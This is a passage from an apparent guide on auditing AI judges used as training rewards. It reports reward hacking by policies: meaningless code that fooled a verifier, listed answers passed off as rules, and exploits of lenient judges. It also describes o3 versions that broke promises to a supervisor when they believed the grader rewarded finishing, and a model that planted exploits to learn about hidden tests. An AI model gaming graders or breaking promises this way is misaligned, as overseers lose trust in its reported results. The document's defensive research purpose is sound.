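Tests before training show the judge's mistakes only on the outputs that exist at that point. Training changes the outputs, so the owner also needs to compare the judge with a better one at regular intervals, as researchers did when they tracked the exploitation of rubrics. In the Python experiment, the real tests served as the better judge, and without them the smaller judge's rising rewards would have looked like progress.

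The comparison takes fewer judgements if the owner samples from the outputs that the training judge accepted. In the example where 0.5% of attempts succeed, a stronger judge would reject about 16 of 20 accepted reports. A random sample of 20 attempts would usually (about nine times in ten) contain at most one accepted report, so it would reveal almost nothing about wrong acceptances. The stronger judge should also check some rejected reports, because rejecting good work misleads training too.

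A larger sample lets the owner notice smaller changes. If the stronger judge rejects 30% of 200 accepted reports, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 33% at the next check could easily be chance, but a rise to 45% would be hard to explain by chance. People should check a few of the stronger judge's verdicts, since two AI judges can share a blind spot.

### Reading the outputs that score highest

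Froger and colleagues discovered a flaw in the first version of their verifier only when they used it as a reward. In tasks that ask the agent to find information, the verifier checks only the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code. The messages contained no useful information, but the language model that compared them with the reference answer accepted them. The team added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

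Someone who read a few of the winning messages would have noticed the problem immediately. The tests on altered actions would probably have missed it, because nobody would think to test a message containing a page of broken code. The 450 labelled runs came from existing models doing the tasks normally, so the verifier's high accuracy on them doesn't show how well it would resist a policy trained against it.

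Other exploits look more like real answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it reproduces the labels. Some models listed the answers instead of finding a rule, writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. A less obvious version had the form of a rule but named individual cars.

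To catch both versions, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 mini produced no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium and 84 at the highest. Across all the models, the ten easier levels of the puzzle produced 40 shortcuts and the ten harder levels 458.

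Models such as GPT-4o, which had not gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, produced none. These models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so a separate training experiment is better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with the same method, using the original verifier for one and the renaming check for the other. Only the copy trained with the original verifier learned the shortcut, midway through training. The study covers one kind of puzzle and models that are now old, but the check applies wherever an output contains a method. If the writer submits a formula for the change in bus use, the owner can run it on a second table with different figures. The result will be right only if the formula calculates the change rather than having the answer typed in.

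Blocking one exploit may only lead the policy to find another. Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which trick a policy would exploit first from how often it produces each trick and how often the judge accepts it, repeated four training runs with one trick blocked by a fixed rule. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same trick first as before. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the policy had originally exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy exploited a different trick.

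Their prediction was right in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the trick brought little advantage. An audit should therefore compare each trick's acceptance rate with that of ordinary answers to similar questions.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of the problems, while the other accepted it for 13%. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few such answers, so accepting them barely lowers a judge's measured accuracy.

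Exploits could have been stopped while they were still rare. In the main runs, the judge had rewarded a trick between 234 and 804 times before the policy began using it heavily. At the lowest rate that led to exploitation, the trick made up about 4% of accepted answers at the start, so reading 50 of them would have turned up at least one example more than 80% of the time. A larger policy may also find exploits that nobody has listed.

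### Retesting after a component changes

A judge can become unreliable without changing if the system it judges changes. Froger and colleagues ran some Gaia2 tasks with a main agent that gave instructions to other agents, each of which operated one app. When all the agents used a weaker model, 8.5% of attempts succeeded. Giving a stronger model to either the main agent or the app agents raised this to between 16% and 18%. With the verifier from the earlier example, that improvement would cut the share of rewards that are undeserved from 18% to about 9%. Replacing a component with a cheaper, weaker one would raise that share again.

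A new component also makes new kinds of mistakes. If the owner replaces the writer, the old list of tricks may no longer apply, and the new writer may often produce something the old one never did. The altered reports are still worth running, but the owner also needs people to label a fresh sample from the whole system. Gaia2's verifier makes such changes easier because it checks what happened in the apps, not which agent did it, so the same reference actions worked when other agents took over the apps.

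Sometimes it is better to retrain whatever guides the components, as Optimas does when it updates its local rewards after each change. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this for written feedback. Its search agent can pause during a run to get advice from a critic, which is the same model in a second role. The critic reads the run so far and suggests what to do next, such as to stop repeating a query.

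Training alternates between the agent and the critic. The agent trains for 100 steps by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether its final answers are correct. A second term raises the reward for asking for advice when runs that asked did better than runs on the same question that didn't, and lowers it when they did worse. A third term penalises repeated requests. The developers then pair recent runs on the same question that were similar up to the first request, where one run succeeded and the other failed. They train the critic to prefer the advice from the successful run. The cycle runs five times.

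On questions that require facts from several documents, the starting model averaged 67.7 across two accuracy measures. Training only the critic raised the average to 71.3. Training only the agent raised it to 84.2 at best and 83.6 at the end, while alternating between the two raised it to 86.6. The critic's advice also became less useful as the agent changed. In the last three cycles, each version of the agent did best with the critic from the same cycle, and the final critic was not the best one for earlier agents.

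The benefit was smaller elsewhere. Averaged over seven question sets, the full method gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% without separate training for the critic. The critic also only gives advice, while the reward still comes mostly from known correct answers. To retrain the research system's judge, the owner would need new labels from people, real tests or a stronger judge with access to the sources.

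### Models that learn to please the grader

A policy can pass all of these checks and still have learned the wrong goal. If the judge rewards good reports, a policy that aims to write good reports and one that aims for whatever the judge rewards will write the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

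Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's described the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

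| Saved version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 also followed the programming style that the grader supposedly preferred more than earlier versions did, but their choices between users, leadership and a fictional law changed much less. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than on others, and the invented documents may have differed in unnoticed ways. The results don't describe the released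 o3, which had safety training.

Rewarding a model for exploits seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference, so the effect may extend beyond the exploits that were rewarded. In an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to target the grader to grow with more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works in many different environments. They also doubt that a wider range of training tasks, the usual remedy for a narrow flaw, would remove it, because training would not penalise a policy that correctly predicts what each grader rewards. As an example of the tendency, they cite a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits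 into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

The owner of the research system should keep the judge's code, prompts and records where no component can read them. The owner can also compare work that the judge can check with work that it can't. Suppose searchers misreport 1% of the figures from sources that the checker can open and 8% of those from sources behind a paywall. The paywalled sources may simply be harder to read, so the owner should compare documents of similar difficulty. If the difference remains, the searchers have probably learned what the checker can see. Telling the searchers in the prompt that some sources will go unchecked would be a less reliable test, since Højmark and colleagues found that capable models may recognise such a statement as a test and act accordingly.
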